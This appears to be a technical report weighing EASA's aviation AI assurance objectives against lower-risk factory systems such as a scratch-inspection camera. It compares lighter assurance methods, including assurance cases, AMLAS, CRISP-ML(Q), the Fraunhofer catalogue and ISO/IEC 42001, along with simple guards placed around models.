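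The team comes from Helmut Schmidt University, Siemens and a Fraunhofer research institute, so it knows industrial practice. However, it gives no cost estimate and doesn't name any objectives that a plant could leave out. It makes the remark in a survey of earlier work, before proposing a lighter method of its own, so it has some incentive to find the existing guidance too heavy. The method borrows the operational design domain from EASA. The team tried it on a model that estimates the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. It expects EU law to class such models as high-risk, so the trial provides little evidence about lower-risk systems.

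A fuller version of the argument has four premises, some better supported than others. First, a failure does less damage in a factory, so assurance prevents less harm. Second, much of the assurance work takes just as long when little is at stake. Third, EASA relies on institutions that a factory lacks, such as an approved design organisation, a certifying authority and someone to assign an assurance level. Fourth, if assurance costs more than it is worth, companies will give up useful systems or produce paperwork that makes no difference.

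### What a failure costs

A plant might use a camera to look for scratches and specks on the plastic front panels of coffee machines. In this invented example, the plant makes 10,000 panels a day for 250 days a year, and 2% have a visible defect, so 50,000 panels a year are defective. If the camera misses 1% of those, 500 reach customers. At €20 each for a replacement and postage, the misses cost €10,000 a year, and halving the miss rate would save €5,000. If an engineer costs €600 a day, the plant could spend about eight days a year on halving the miss rate before the work cost more than it saved.

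False alarms matter more here. If the camera wrongly rejects 1% of the 2.45 million good panels and each costs €3 to make, the plant loses €73,500 a year. An aviation safety assessment would concentrate on missed defects, because a false alarm mainly takes up workshop time. A plant that copied it could collect a lot of evidence about the error that costs it less.

The premise is true of lower-risk systems by definition, but not of industry in general. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026), by two researchers at the automation equipment maker ABB, describes a language model that answers operators' questions in a process plant. An operator could ask it for a more profitable way to run the process and get unsafe instructions, which might cause a major upset. A manager could easily assume such a tool is harmless because it only gives advice.

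### Work that does not shrink

All 21 objectives in EASA's trustworthiness analysis apply whatever the risk, though some take only a sentence to answer. A bigger difficulty is that a factory may have only one system over which to spread the cost of meeting them. Tan and Hoffmann point out that engineers adapt each industrial machine to its own purpose, so a company can't simply combine the data from machines of the same type.

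Suppose the assurance work takes 60 days and costs €36,000. An aircraft maker that installs the system in 300 aircraft pays €120 for each. The coffee machine plant pays the whole €36,000 for one camera, which is more than seven years of the €5,000 annual saving. This argument is weaker for standard products, because a supplier that sells the same inspection station to 200 plants can test the software and the screens once, although each plant still needs images of its own parts.

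Retraining a model can mean repeating the assurance work. Aviation assumes a fairly stable design, and an approved design organisation has to classify each change as major or minor. EASA says it may need new criteria for classifying changes that involve AI. The coffee machine plant might introduce a new colour every two months and retrain the model each time. Ten days of assurance work for each new version would take 60 days a year, while a half-day test with a box of known good and bad panels would take three.

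A plant that tolerates more misses needs fewer test samples, but the records and analyses around the test stay about the same size.

### Money, skills and failure data

*Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Schieseck et al., 2024) reviews 55 papers, standards, surveys and reports, and sorts the obstacles to industrial AI into 16 types. Companies have to pay first for computing equipment and training, then for monitoring and retraining. They also need people who understand both AI and the machine in question. Small and medium-sized firms find it especially hard to raise the money and hire the experts.

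The sources in the review most often discuss data and trustworthiness. Practitioners, particularly in smaller firms, often cite money, the choice of method and the shortage of skilled staff, which researchers have studied less. This suggests that researchers underestimate the expense and effort on which the argument depends. But the review only counts how many sources mention each obstacle, and doesn't measure the money or working time involved. It is also more than two years old, and tools for building models have improved considerably since then. The shortage of people who can train a model may have eased, but firms still need someone who knows which marks on a panel a customer will accept.

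The review also cites a 2023 Boston Consulting Group survey in which 89% of manufacturers regarded AI as essential and 68% had started to introduce it. Only 16% of those that had started had met their targets. Industrial AI is evidently difficult, but these figures don't show that assurance is the reason.

More recently, Tan and Hoffmann describe industrial data sets as small, often sparse, and made up mostly of sensor readings and tables, whereas consumer companies have millions of labelled photographs. They also report that companies overhaul plants every few years without updating the engineering data. This is a bad sign for any method that depends on careful records, because a company that doesn't update its pipe drawings probably won't update the description of a model's operational design domain either.

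Examples of failure are particularly scarce because plants try to prevent failures. Suppose a plant has 40 bearings of one type and each fails about once in five years, so about eight fail each year. If the plant's predictive maintenance model catches all eight, the plant can say with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than about 31% of failures. To support a limit of 1%, it would need about 37 years of failures without a miss. This is a good reason not to demand aviation-style test evidence from such a plant. Because the plant can learn so little from its own test, it also has reason to take more care with other evidence, such as whether the sensors work.

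In a 2026 text on amending the AI Act, the Council of the EU recognises that companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms face administrative burdens similar to those smaller firms face, and calls for proportionality. The text concerns the AI Act rather than aviation guidance, and doesn't put a figure on the burden.

### Institutions that factories lack

In its example of damage detection in aircraft, EASA can rely heavily on existing arrangements. Aviation rules already require workshops to calibrate their tools to an officially recognised standard. For many inspections, the aircraft manufacturer defines test pieces with artificial defects of a certain type and size. Inspectors must qualify for particular methods on particular structures. A workshop may use different equipment if it shows the authority that the equipment detects damage equally well.

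EASA proposes to treat a machine-learning model in the same way. The manufacturer would define a standard data set, and the workshop would train the model on it, then show that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly. Testing the model on the same samples used to train it would prove little, so the workshop would still need the separate test set that EASA requires elsewhere in the guidance.

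A coffee machine plant starts with none of these arrangements. No manufacturer's manual defines its test pieces, and no authority compares its camera with the old method. Nobody assigns the camera an assurance level, so the plant can't look up which objectives are optional. EASA's provisions for organisations mostly describe how to adapt existing processes, such as reporting incidents, supervising suppliers and independently monitoring the company's procedures. A small plant might have to set up several of these processes first.

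But factories have institutions of their own. A customer can supply a panel with the worst scratch it will accept, which serves much the same purpose as the aircraft manufacturer's test piece. Many plants have a quality department that carries out audits and investigates complaints.

Functions that protect people have a formal system too. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems. The company identifies situations that could injure someone and assesses the risk, and an independent body checks whether the company has met the standard. Developers choose safety measures according to a safety integrity level, industry's rough equivalent of an assurance level. But *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing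 AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that Europe's machinery standards did not address machine learning for such functions.

So industry has safety levels and certifiers for equipment that could injure people, though not yet a good way to apply them to trained models. It has no comparable system for a camera that looks for scratches. The premise that industry lacks these institutions is therefore most accurate for the systems with the least at stake. For those systems, no one would read many of the documents that EASA asks for in its guidance. For example, a written justification of the AI level is useful to an authority that might disagree with it, but the plant's engineers already know that the camera works by itself.

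### Abandoned systems and empty paperwork

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2024. All considered it important to be able to explain how a model reaches its results, but most development projects left this work out. One reason was that it didn't seem worth paying for, especially when an outside customer had commissioned the project.

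Teams that used explanation methods often chose one that was easy to set up. Many used SHAP, free software that estimates how much each input contributed to a result, even though the interviewees doubted its reliability. This roughly fits the argument that an engineer who has to supply an explanation, but has no budget for a good one, will use whatever is easiest to produce. But the researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and asked about explanations, not EASA's guidance, so the interviews make the problem plausible but don't show how common it is.

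A plant that created an ethics review board only because EASA suggests one could easily lose interest in it, as companies seem to have lost interest in publishing AI ethics guidelines. According to Tan and Hoffmann, AlgorithmWatch collected more than 165 sets of these guidelines, and companies published most of them between 2017 and 2019. Some companies also set up ethics boards. The companies' aims included winning customers' trust, appearing trustworthy to the public and avoiding unnecessary legislation. AlgorithmWatch has since stopped collecting guidelines, partly because companies were publishing fewer. This decline doesn't prove that existing boards are idle.

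A company can also lose a useful system through too little assurance. Tan and Hoffmann write that plant operators and technicians will turn off software the first time it gives a false result they can't explain. Windmann and colleagues (2025) describe a lack of trustworthiness as a central barrier to industrial AI, partly because models are often not robust. Some of the manufacturers that missed their targets in the 2023 survey may have needed more testing.

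None of these works counts the systems that companies abandoned because assurance cost too much, so the premise about abandoned systems is the weakest of the four. Still, aviation researchers also seem to find assurance burdensome. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes automating part of it and summarising the results in a profile like a nutrition label.

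### An aircraft inspection and a production line

Comparing two inspection systems shows more precisely where the guidance is too heavy. In EASA's use case, an inspector warms part of an aircraft and photographs it with a portable infrared camera in a colder room. Damage changes how the material holds and conducts heat, so water inside a panel or separated layers show up in the image. The model highlights suspicious areas and reports the type and severity of the damage. The inspector then decides whether the part is sound, has damage within the allowed limits, or needs closer inspection or repair.

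EASA classifies this as Level 1B because the system supports a decision that the inspector makes and signs for. EASA expects the system to make inspections more consistent, particularly at night, when much maintenance is done and people's attention varies. It also warns that inspectors may look less carefully once they trust the system. Many of these inspections are meant to find damage before it grows enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

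The camera at the coffee machine plant does a similar visual task. It photographs each panel, and an arm pushes the rejected ones into a bin without human approval. Like the tile sorter, this system would be at Level 3, which the 2024 guidance doesn't cover. The comparison below sets that aside and looks at what the plant would gain from meeting each objective.

EASA works through only three objectives for its use case and has published no list for factories, so the verdicts here are matters of judgement. "Keep" means the plant does the work, perhaps with shorter records, "shrink" means it does a much smaller version, and "drop" means it does no separate work. Twenty of the 130 objectives cover features that neither this system nor the crack detector has, which leaves 110 for each.

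| Objectives | Subject | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO-04 | How people use the system, and its limits | Keep | Staff need to know which panels and lighting it suits |
| CO-01 to CO-03, CO-05, CO-06 | Users, tasks, functions and system boundary | Shrink | A paragraph can describe one camera and one arm |
| CL-01 | AI level | Drop | Nothing in the plant depends on it |
| SA-01 | Safety assessment | Shrink | The plant confirms that a bad panel can't hurt anyone, then estimates the costs |
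| SA-02, SA-03 | Data from service and alarm thresholds | Keep | A sudden change in the reject rate is a cheap warning |
| IS-01 to IS-03 | Information security | Shrink | Ordinary network security covers most of the risk |
| ET-03 | Data protection | Keep | The law applies anyway if the camera films workers |
| ET-07, ET-08 | Training and lost skills | Shrink | Someone has to inspect by hand during a breakdown |
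| ET-01, ET-02, ET-04 to ET-06 | Other ethics questions | Drop | The camera judges plastic, and nobody uses it as an adviser |

The two systems differ most in their safety assessments. For the aircraft tool, the company has to estimate how often the model and the inspector will miss the same damage, and what might then happen to the structure. The plant only has to show that a scratched panel is harmless. The arm could still trap someone's hand, but the plant has to guard against that whether or not the camera uses AI.

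AI assurance has more objectives, and the verdicts are more mixed.

| Objectives | Subject | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-02 to DA-04, DA-10 | Requirements, operational design domain, data quality and final check | Keep | They settle what counts as a scratch and how many misses are acceptable |
| DA-01, DA-05, DA-07 | Plan, image preparation and review of requirements | Shrink | One meeting with the customer can settle most of it |
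| DA-06, DA-08, DA-09 | Architecture and handover to the safety assessment | Drop | No separate safety team needs them |
| DM-01, DM-02-SL, DM-06 | Collecting, labelling and separating images | Keep | Wrong labels and repeated images spoil any model |
| DM-03 to DM-05, DM-07, DM-08 | Preparing and checking the data | Shrink | A second person can relabel a sample |
| LM-01, LM-02, LM-05, LM-15 | Describing the model and its training | Shrink | The supplier's training log is enough |
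| LM-09, LM-10, LM-12, LM-13 | Tests before conversion | Shrink | The full test comes later, on the line |
| LM-03, LM-04, LM-06 to LM-08, LM-11, LM-14, LM-16 | Training tools, generalisation bounds, repeatability and completeness of tests | Drop | The test on the line measures what the plant cares about |
| IMP-08, IMP-10, IMP-11 | Tests on the final equipment | Keep | They can reveal faults from any earlier step |
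| IMP-01 to IMP-07, IMP-09, IMP-12 | Checks of each step in the conversion | Drop | If the final test fails, going back costs little |
| CM-01 | Version control | Keep | The plant can return to the last model that worked |
| QA-01 | Checks that staff followed the process | Drop | Bad results soon become visible |
| EXP-05, EXP-06 | Monitoring inputs and outputs | Keep | Lamps fade and lenses get dirty |
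| EXP-04, EXP-08, EXP-09 | Confidence scores and records | Shrink | A few weeks of images will do |
| EXP-01 to EXP-03, EXP-07 | Explanations for engineers and authorities, and confidence monitoring | Drop | No authority will investigate a scratched panel |

The plant saves the most work by testing the finished camera once, on the line, and looking for the cause of a fault only if the result is bad. It still has to do nearly all the work with images, because wrong labels do as much damage here as in aviation. Even with their lighter method, Windmann and colleagues found that most of the effort went into organising the data and test scenarios.

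The test is manageable for this plant. If the camera catches every defect in a sample of 299 defective panels, the plant can say with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1% of defective panels. If 2% of panels are defective, the plant would have to check about 15,000 panels, or a day and a half of production, to find 299. People would have to inspect them all by hand, because the panels the camera rejects don't include the defective ones it misses. At five seconds per panel, this would take about 21 hours. A plant that makes 500 parts a day with one defect in a thousand would need more than two years of production to collect 299 defective parts.

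The aircraft workshop has a harder task even for the same limit. It has to detect three kinds of damage in composite panels: water inside the panel, layers that have come apart, and skin that has separated from the core. To support a miss rate under 1% for each kind, the workshop would need 897 defective test pieces in total. EASA restricts each configuration of the system to the type of structure it was trained on, so the workshop would need more test pieces for any other type.

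The last two blocks lose the most.

| Objectives | Subject | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-18 | Training for alarms | Keep | Operators need to know when to stop the line |
| EXP-11, EXP-12, EXP-19, HF-26, HF-28 to HF-31 | Clear displays, user errors and fault messages | Shrink | An outline around each defect and a warning about wrong product settings cover most of it |
| EXP-10, EXP-13 to EXP-17, HF-01 to HF-09, HF-24, HF-25, HF-27, HF-32 to HF-34 | Tailored explanations, teamwork and help with repairs | Drop | The camera works alone, and a technician can repair it |
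| SRM-01, SRM-02 | Extra layer of protection | Shrink | A worker checks a few accepted panels every shift |

Of the 110 objectives that remained, the plant would keep 18, scale down 40 and drop 52. These counts make the gap between the two systems look larger than it is. HF-01 to HF-09 concern human-AI teaming, so they would barely apply to a Level 1B inspection tool either. Some of the other dropped objectives, probably including the one on generalisation bounds, would also be optional for an aircraft system at level D. Another engineer might sort a dozen objectives differently, but all 110 would be hard to justify for a camera that looks for scratches.

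### The same camera on brake discs

If the production line made brake discs instead of panels, and everything else stayed the same, a thin mark on the surface could be a crack, and a missed crack could injure a driver. The camera would no longer count as a lower-risk system, and 30 of the 52 dropped objectives would apply again.

They include all 25 that the plant dropped from AI assurance. The plant could do without checks on each step of the conversion because a bad result would soon show up and cost little. But a cracked disc may pass the final test and break two years later, so the plant needs to find errors in the process itself. IMP-01 to IMP-07, IMP-09 and IMP-12 therefore apply again, along with QA-01, which requires a check that staff followed the process. DA-06, DA-08 and DA-09 also apply because there is now a safety assessment that needs their results. So do the explanations for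 engineers and investigators (EXP-01 to EXP-03), since someone may have to find out why the camera passed a disc that broke.

A test on the line can no longer provide enough evidence by itself, so LM-04 and the other objectives on training and test coverage apply again. To show that the camera misses fewer than one cracked disc in 10,000, the plant would have to test about 30,000 cracked discs without a miss. If one disc in 1,000 has a crack, it would have to make about 30 million discs to get that many. The plant could instead accept a higher limit on the camera's miss rate and add an independent inspection, for example with magnetic particles that gather at cracks. SRM-01 and SRM-02, which had been reduced to a few hand checks per shift, would then cover a complete second inspection.

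If inspectors share the work with the camera, the plant also has to consider whether they rely on it too much (ET-02), how the work is divided between them and the camera (HF-27), and whether they need explanations and can trust them (EXP-10 and EXP-17). CL-01 applies again because it matters who can overrule the camera. Some of the objectives that had required less work also require more again. For example, the plant would want to keep each image with the disc's serial number for as long as the disc might be on the road, rather than for only a few weeks.

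The other 22 objectives are excluded, including the general ethics assessment, the environmental analysis, explanations that users can customise, and most of the objectives on teamwork. Even for a part that can kill someone, a plant would have little use for guidance on how an AI system should negotiate tasks with a pilot.

The model, the camera and the lamps are the same in both cases. A supplier therefore can't decide once how much assurance its product needs, and the plant would have to go through the list again before moving the camera to another line.

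### Optional guidance as a model

One reply to this complaint is that no factory has to follow aviation guidance. If the guidance is too heavy for the coffee machine plant, the plant can ignore it and save the full €36,000.

This is legally correct, but engineers elsewhere still look to EASA for a model. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the agency's work "one of the most ambitious public studies for machine learning certification". In 2025, Windmann and colleagues found that general standards for managing AI risk call for companies to assess robustness but don't prescribe particular measurements or tests. An engineer who wants those details may turn to aviation simply because EASA has written them down. A cautious customer could then copy EASA's list of objectives into a purchase contract, and the plant would have to meet them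 after all. This is a risk, but none of these authors reports that it has happened.

EASA doesn't seem to want its guidance used in this way. Even within aviation, it hopes to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN. It offered the Asian and Pacific authorities common terms and a page of questions instead of the full list. The plant could answer most of these questions for its camera in an afternoon. They include what decisions the system may influence, what it should not be used for, whether the tests cover unusual conditions, and how the company will notice when performance gets worse.

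A plant short of money that chooses from a long list of objectives may drop the expensive ones instead of the useless ones. For example, paying two people to label the same thousand panels and resolve their disagreements is tedious and fairly costly, but it is probably worth more to the plant than most of the 52 objectives it could safely drop.

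## Lighter assurance methods and what trials of them found

A plant that drops half of EASA's objectives still has to organise its work on the other half, and it can use one of several methods for assuring machine learning that researchers and standards bodies outside aviation have published. Some guide the work on a single model, while others deal mainly with the company that builds or uses it. Researchers have tried three of these methods, on a simulated car, an art installation and a fictional robot company.

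### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a claim, such as that a mobile robot will not hit anyone, and splits it into smaller claims until a test result, calculation or document can support each one. The developer also writes down the assumptions behind the argument. If the robot detects workers with an infrared camera, one assumption is that their clothes don't hide their body heat, so the plant may have to restrict what they wear.

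Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, recommend this approach for machinery in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has tables of suitable measures for each safety integrity level, but Adler and Kläs doubt that adding tables for machine learning would work. The standard's probability targets apply only to random hardware faults, and nobody has stated how effective the existing software measures are meant to be, so there is no benchmark for new measures for trained models. If developers applied the hardware targets anyway, most models would fail. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Adler and Kläs estimated in 2022 that common classification models get between one in ten and one in a thousand cases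 wrong.

They propose that the developer argue four points instead:

1. Conventional software could hardly do the model's job.
2. The rest of the system limits the harm from the model's errors as far as is reasonably practicable, for example by rejecting implausible outputs.
3. The developer has made each dangerous kind of error as unlikely as is reasonably practicable.
4. The remaining error rate meets a stated target, and the test data were good enough to show it.

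The first point would stop some projects, because a plant that wants a model to check whether jars have lids may find that a light sensor is enough. After installation, a plant can attach measurements to the argument's claims and assumptions. For example, if the argument assumes that people rarely cross the robot's path, a counter can show when crossings become more frequent.

Adler and Kläs discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards groups. They consider assurance cases cost-efficient because the work goes into what makes the system safer, but they accept that a checklist takes less thought and can be quicker and cheaper. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit a case. Manufacturers hardly use assurance cases, perhaps because their systems are simpler and less dangerous than cars or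 aircraft. For the scratch camera at the coffee machine plant, the argument could fit on a page, and its main claim would be about quality.

### AMLAS and a simulated emergency brake

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives developers templates for such arguments. AMLAS has 17 activities in six stages, and at the end of each stage the developer fills in a template with that stage's evidence. The examples below come from SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues assured with AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

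| Stage | What the developer does | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model | The model has to recognise pedestrians in the car's path |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the model | It may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images at up to 50 metres |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks three separate data sets | The images show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away |
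| 4. Model learning | Trains the model and tests it internally | The internal test uses 139,526 images |
| 5. Model verification | Tests it on data that had no influence on training | The test uses 208,884 more images, some of them of children, whom the model had never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Builds the model into the system and tests the whole | The car drives through 38 simulated scenarios |

In the third stage, the developer specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues use a study of eye images to show why accurate labels matter. Three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote, and later settled their disagreements by discussion. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. A plant could copy this step without adopting the rest of AMLAS.

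Most of AMLAS's six stages cover the same ground as EASA's learning assurance. However, AMLAS deals only with the machine-learning component, and the safety requirements have to come from an assessment of the whole system. A plant whose camera can't hurt anyone has no such requirements and would have to start from a quality target. AMLAS was also written mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, with a delivery vehicle as a worked example.

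SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. When a radar detects an object ahead, a neural network classifies the camera image, and the car brakes if the object is classified as a pedestrian. The developers restricted it to country roads in good visibility. In the fifth stage, the network missed a pedestrian in only 0.18% of images at up to 50 metres. But it wrongly detected one in 0.21% of images at up to 80 metres, about twice the permitted 0.1%. False detections matter because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. SMIRK therefore uses a second network to reject objects that look too unlike the pedestrians in the training data. With this check, false detections fell to 0.015% and misses rose to 3.2%.

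Both figures were within the limits. In simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 encounters with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for cones or other objects.

However, Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that nearly all the additional misses were men. The second network raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600, but the number of missed women only from 74 to 87, in about 69,000 images of each. If men made up half the adults at up to 50 metres, SMIRK missed roughly 8% of them at that distance, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. The paper singles out children as the most troublesome group and shows that their miss rate, 0.81%, is well within the limit, but it doesn't apply the same test to men.

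Even for such a restricted system, AMLAS led to 34 pieces of evidence and a safety case that Borg and colleagues describe as large. The companies in the project were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. But the developers had built a prototype before they began the formal work and could still use what they had learned from it. A plant with a working camera could therefore start the formal work late without discarding all its earlier work.

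### A process for ordinary projects

*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) is more concerned with machine-learning projects that fail commercially. The paper, by a team from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, divides a project into six phases: understanding the business and its data, preparing the data, building the model, evaluating it, putting it into service, and monitoring and maintaining it. For each task, the project team writes down the requirements and what could go wrong. If a risk is too high, the team chooses a way to reduce it before moving on.

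The first phase includes setting targets for the business, the model and the finances. Studer and colleagues give the example of a factory where manual quality checks fail 3% of the time. The business target is a failure rate below 3%, the model's target is an accuracy above 97%, and the financial target might be a saving per part. That accuracy target would not be enough at the coffee machine plant, where only 2% of panels are defective, because a camera that accepted every panel would be 98% accurate. Studer and colleagues mention that data scientists might also try to find more of the defective items, and this plant would need a separate target for that.

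Much of the advice for the later phases is practical enough for a small team. The team should start with a simple model and add complexity only if it helps. It should also train the model several times from different random starting values and report the average, because the best result may be luck. Ideally, separate people collect the final test images, and nobody gives the images to a supplier. An expert should check what the model has learned, since one image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Before launch, the team should prepare a fallback, such as the previous version. Afterwards, it should compare new inputs with the training data, which can reveal an ageing sensor or a change in a signal's units.

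Studer and colleagues also advise stopping or pausing a project that has too little data. This could save a plant more money than any later test. They expect early checks to pay for themselves because errors usually cost more to fix later, but they did not measure this. They warn that their process isn't designed for safety-critical systems. It is probably the closest fit of the methods described here for a camera that looks for scratches.

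### The Fraunhofer catalogue and an art installation

The AI Assessment Catalogue, published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer in 2023, is a detailed questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first describes the system and its life cycle, then rates how much harm a failure could do under each heading. The assessor can skip the detailed analysis for headings rated low. For the others, the assessor sets objectives and criteria, lists the protective measures, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, the assessor checks for conflicts between headings. A harmless system therefore needs much less work, which isn't true of EASA's trustworthiness analysis. For the scratch camera, reliability might be the only heading that needs detailed analysis.

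Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried the catalogue on RIOT, a film installation whose story changes with the viewer's facial expression. A small neural network with 15,640 parameters classifies each face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. They rated the system low on transparency and on safety and security, and medium on the rest, then analysed reliability and fairness in detail. They concluded that the system could pass on reliability with better documentation and more robustness tests, but could not pass on fairness because the developers had never defined which groups to compare or how.

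The catalogue gave the work a clear structure, and its detailed questions made it hard to overlook a topic. Autischer and colleagues found the overview of the life cycle especially useful. But the process was slow, some questions were nearly identical, and the catalogue gave no guidance on how to answer any of the questions. Autischer and colleagues thought another catalogue, by five European audit offices, might be quicker, although it requires more expertise.

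A more serious weakness is that the catalogue relies on documents and never requires the assessor to examine the code. For RIOT, the documents were mostly articles, videos and public web pages. The artists had not disclosed which trained model they used, so Autischer and colleagues assumed it was the standard version. They may therefore have assessed a different model from the one in the installation. The same could happen in a factory if a supplier updates a camera's model and nobody updates the documents.

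The original developers were no longer available to correct the faults, so Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the network, used data with information on age and ethnicity, and repeated the assessment. The new version was more accurate and met the criteria for reliability and fairness. Technical tests also revealed inconsistent performance and gaps in the test procedures, which a review of documents could have missed. The catalogue seems to have worked better as a guide during development than as a check at the end. However, the same people built and assessed the system. No accredited body took part, so this was assurance rather than certification, despite the paper's title.

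### ISO/IEC 42001 and an invented robot company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which comprises a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for controlling its use of AI. Certification is voluntary. Accredited bodies issue certificates that are typically valid for three years, with an audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

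The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, which many manufacturers already follow. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) suggests that such a company can add the AI standard "with minimal effort". When TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, introduced an AI assistant, it began by comparing the new requirements with its existing management systems, as *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes.

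A certificate covers the company's management, not its products. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it shows that the company has an audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A plant could hold a certificate while its camera missed half the scratches, at least until its own procedures caught the problem.

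Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure this gap. They turned the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions. For each question, the assessor recorded whether the company met the requirement and also scored five aspects of the practice from 0 to 4: traceability, consistent use, monitoring, improvement, and coordination between parts of the system. The method also produces a record of which part of the system is affected and a recommendation for what to do next.

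Surve and colleagues tested the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented operator of mobile robots, and wrote the company's documents themselves. Meridian has a good emergency stop system, but nobody monitors how well its models perform in service. Its management system also does not cover the network that carries stop commands to the robots. Of the 159 audit rows, 143 (89.9%) conformed to the standard. A conforming row counted as "high assurance" if its average score for monitoring, improvement and coordination was at least 2.5, and only 49 of the 143 did (34.3%). Surve and colleagues chose this rule themselves, so they also tried four others.

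| Rule for high assurance | Rows that qualify | Share of the 143 conforming rows |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores at least 2.5 (baseline) | 49 | 34.3% |
| Average of the three scores at least 2.25 | 63 | 44.1% |
| Average of the three scores at least 2.75 | 32 | 22.4% |
| Average at least 2.5 and none of the three below 2 | 43 | 30.1% |
| Average of all five scores at least 2.5 | 66 | 46.2% |

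Most conforming rows fall short under every rule, but this result depends on how the researchers wrote and scored Meridian's documents. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how many real companies have the same gap. The example illustrates how a company can meet a requirement on paper with little evidence that the practice keeps working.

Seven of Meridian's answers were major nonconformities, and an auditor would normally withhold a certificate until the company had dealt with them, so Meridian isn't quite an example of a certified company with hidden faults. Of the 159 rows, 127 concern general management and only 32 concern particular parts of the robots.

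Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. They answered 51 questions from public reports, and 50 of the answers were failures. This was to be expected, because accident reports concentrate on what went wrong. The result shows that the questions can be used to describe an accident afterwards, but not that using them would have prevented it.

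### How the methods compare

| Method | Kept from the aviation approach | Dropped | Who checks the result | Cost, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Operating conditions, error rates linked to dangers, monitoring | The fixed list of objectives | An auditor, or a customer who can follow the argument | Little paperwork for a simple system, but scarce expert time |
| AMLAS | Requirements, separate data sets, tests of the model and the whole system | AI levels and ethics; security and usability unless they affect safety | Whoever reviews the system's safety case | 34 pieces of evidence, even for a restricted use |
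| CRISP-ML(Q) | Data quality, separate test data, robustness, monitoring | Safety assessment and outside approval | The company's own experts | Staff time, some of which early fixes may save |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Documented risk analysis, including ethical questions | Detailed analysis where little harm is possible | An assessor inside or outside the company | Slow to complete; the trial gave no hours |
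| ISO/IEC 42001 | Responsibilities, internal audits and improvement | Tests of any particular model | An accredited body, every year | Audit fees and staff time; less for companies with similar systems |

### A simple check around the model

Plant operators can also accept that a model is unreliable and put a simple, well-tested check, called a guard or safety cage, between the model and anything it could damage. According to a summary in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, described in 2025 how a strongly assured guard or a different kind of backup can compensate for a component that developers can assure only weakly.

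The guard then needs more assurance than the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore recommends keeping machine learning out of the guard, because nobody may be able to verify what a learned guard will do. SMIRK's second network was a learned guard. It worked poorly at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. It still wrongly rejected simulated men in about 2,500 images. A guard written as a rule of a few lines can also be wrong, but a tester can find out exactly what it rejects.

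Suppose a model sets the temperature of a tile kiln. The plant could build a guard as follows:

1. Its engineers decide which settings are acceptable, for example 1,150 to 1,200°C, with no change of more than 5 degrees in ten minutes.
2. They program these limits into a conventional controller, which has its own temperature sensor.
3. They decide what happens when the guard rejects a setting. It might keep the last accepted one and alert the operator.
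4. They feed the guard deliberately bad settings and confirm that none gets through.
5. They log each rejection, since a sudden increase may mean that something is wrong with the model.

The plant can assure the guard by existing methods and test the model mainly for whether it saves energy. AMLAS also lets developers set a less demanding requirement for a model that a conventional component backs up. But the guard prevents only extreme errors. A setting of 1,160°C may be within the limits and still ruin a particular glaze. Narrower limits would protect more batches but leave the model less room to save energy.

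For predictive maintenance, the plant could let the model bring a replacement forward but never postpone it beyond the usual service interval. If the model misses a worn bearing, the plant is no worse off than without the model. However, the plant gives up the savings from running good bearings for longer.

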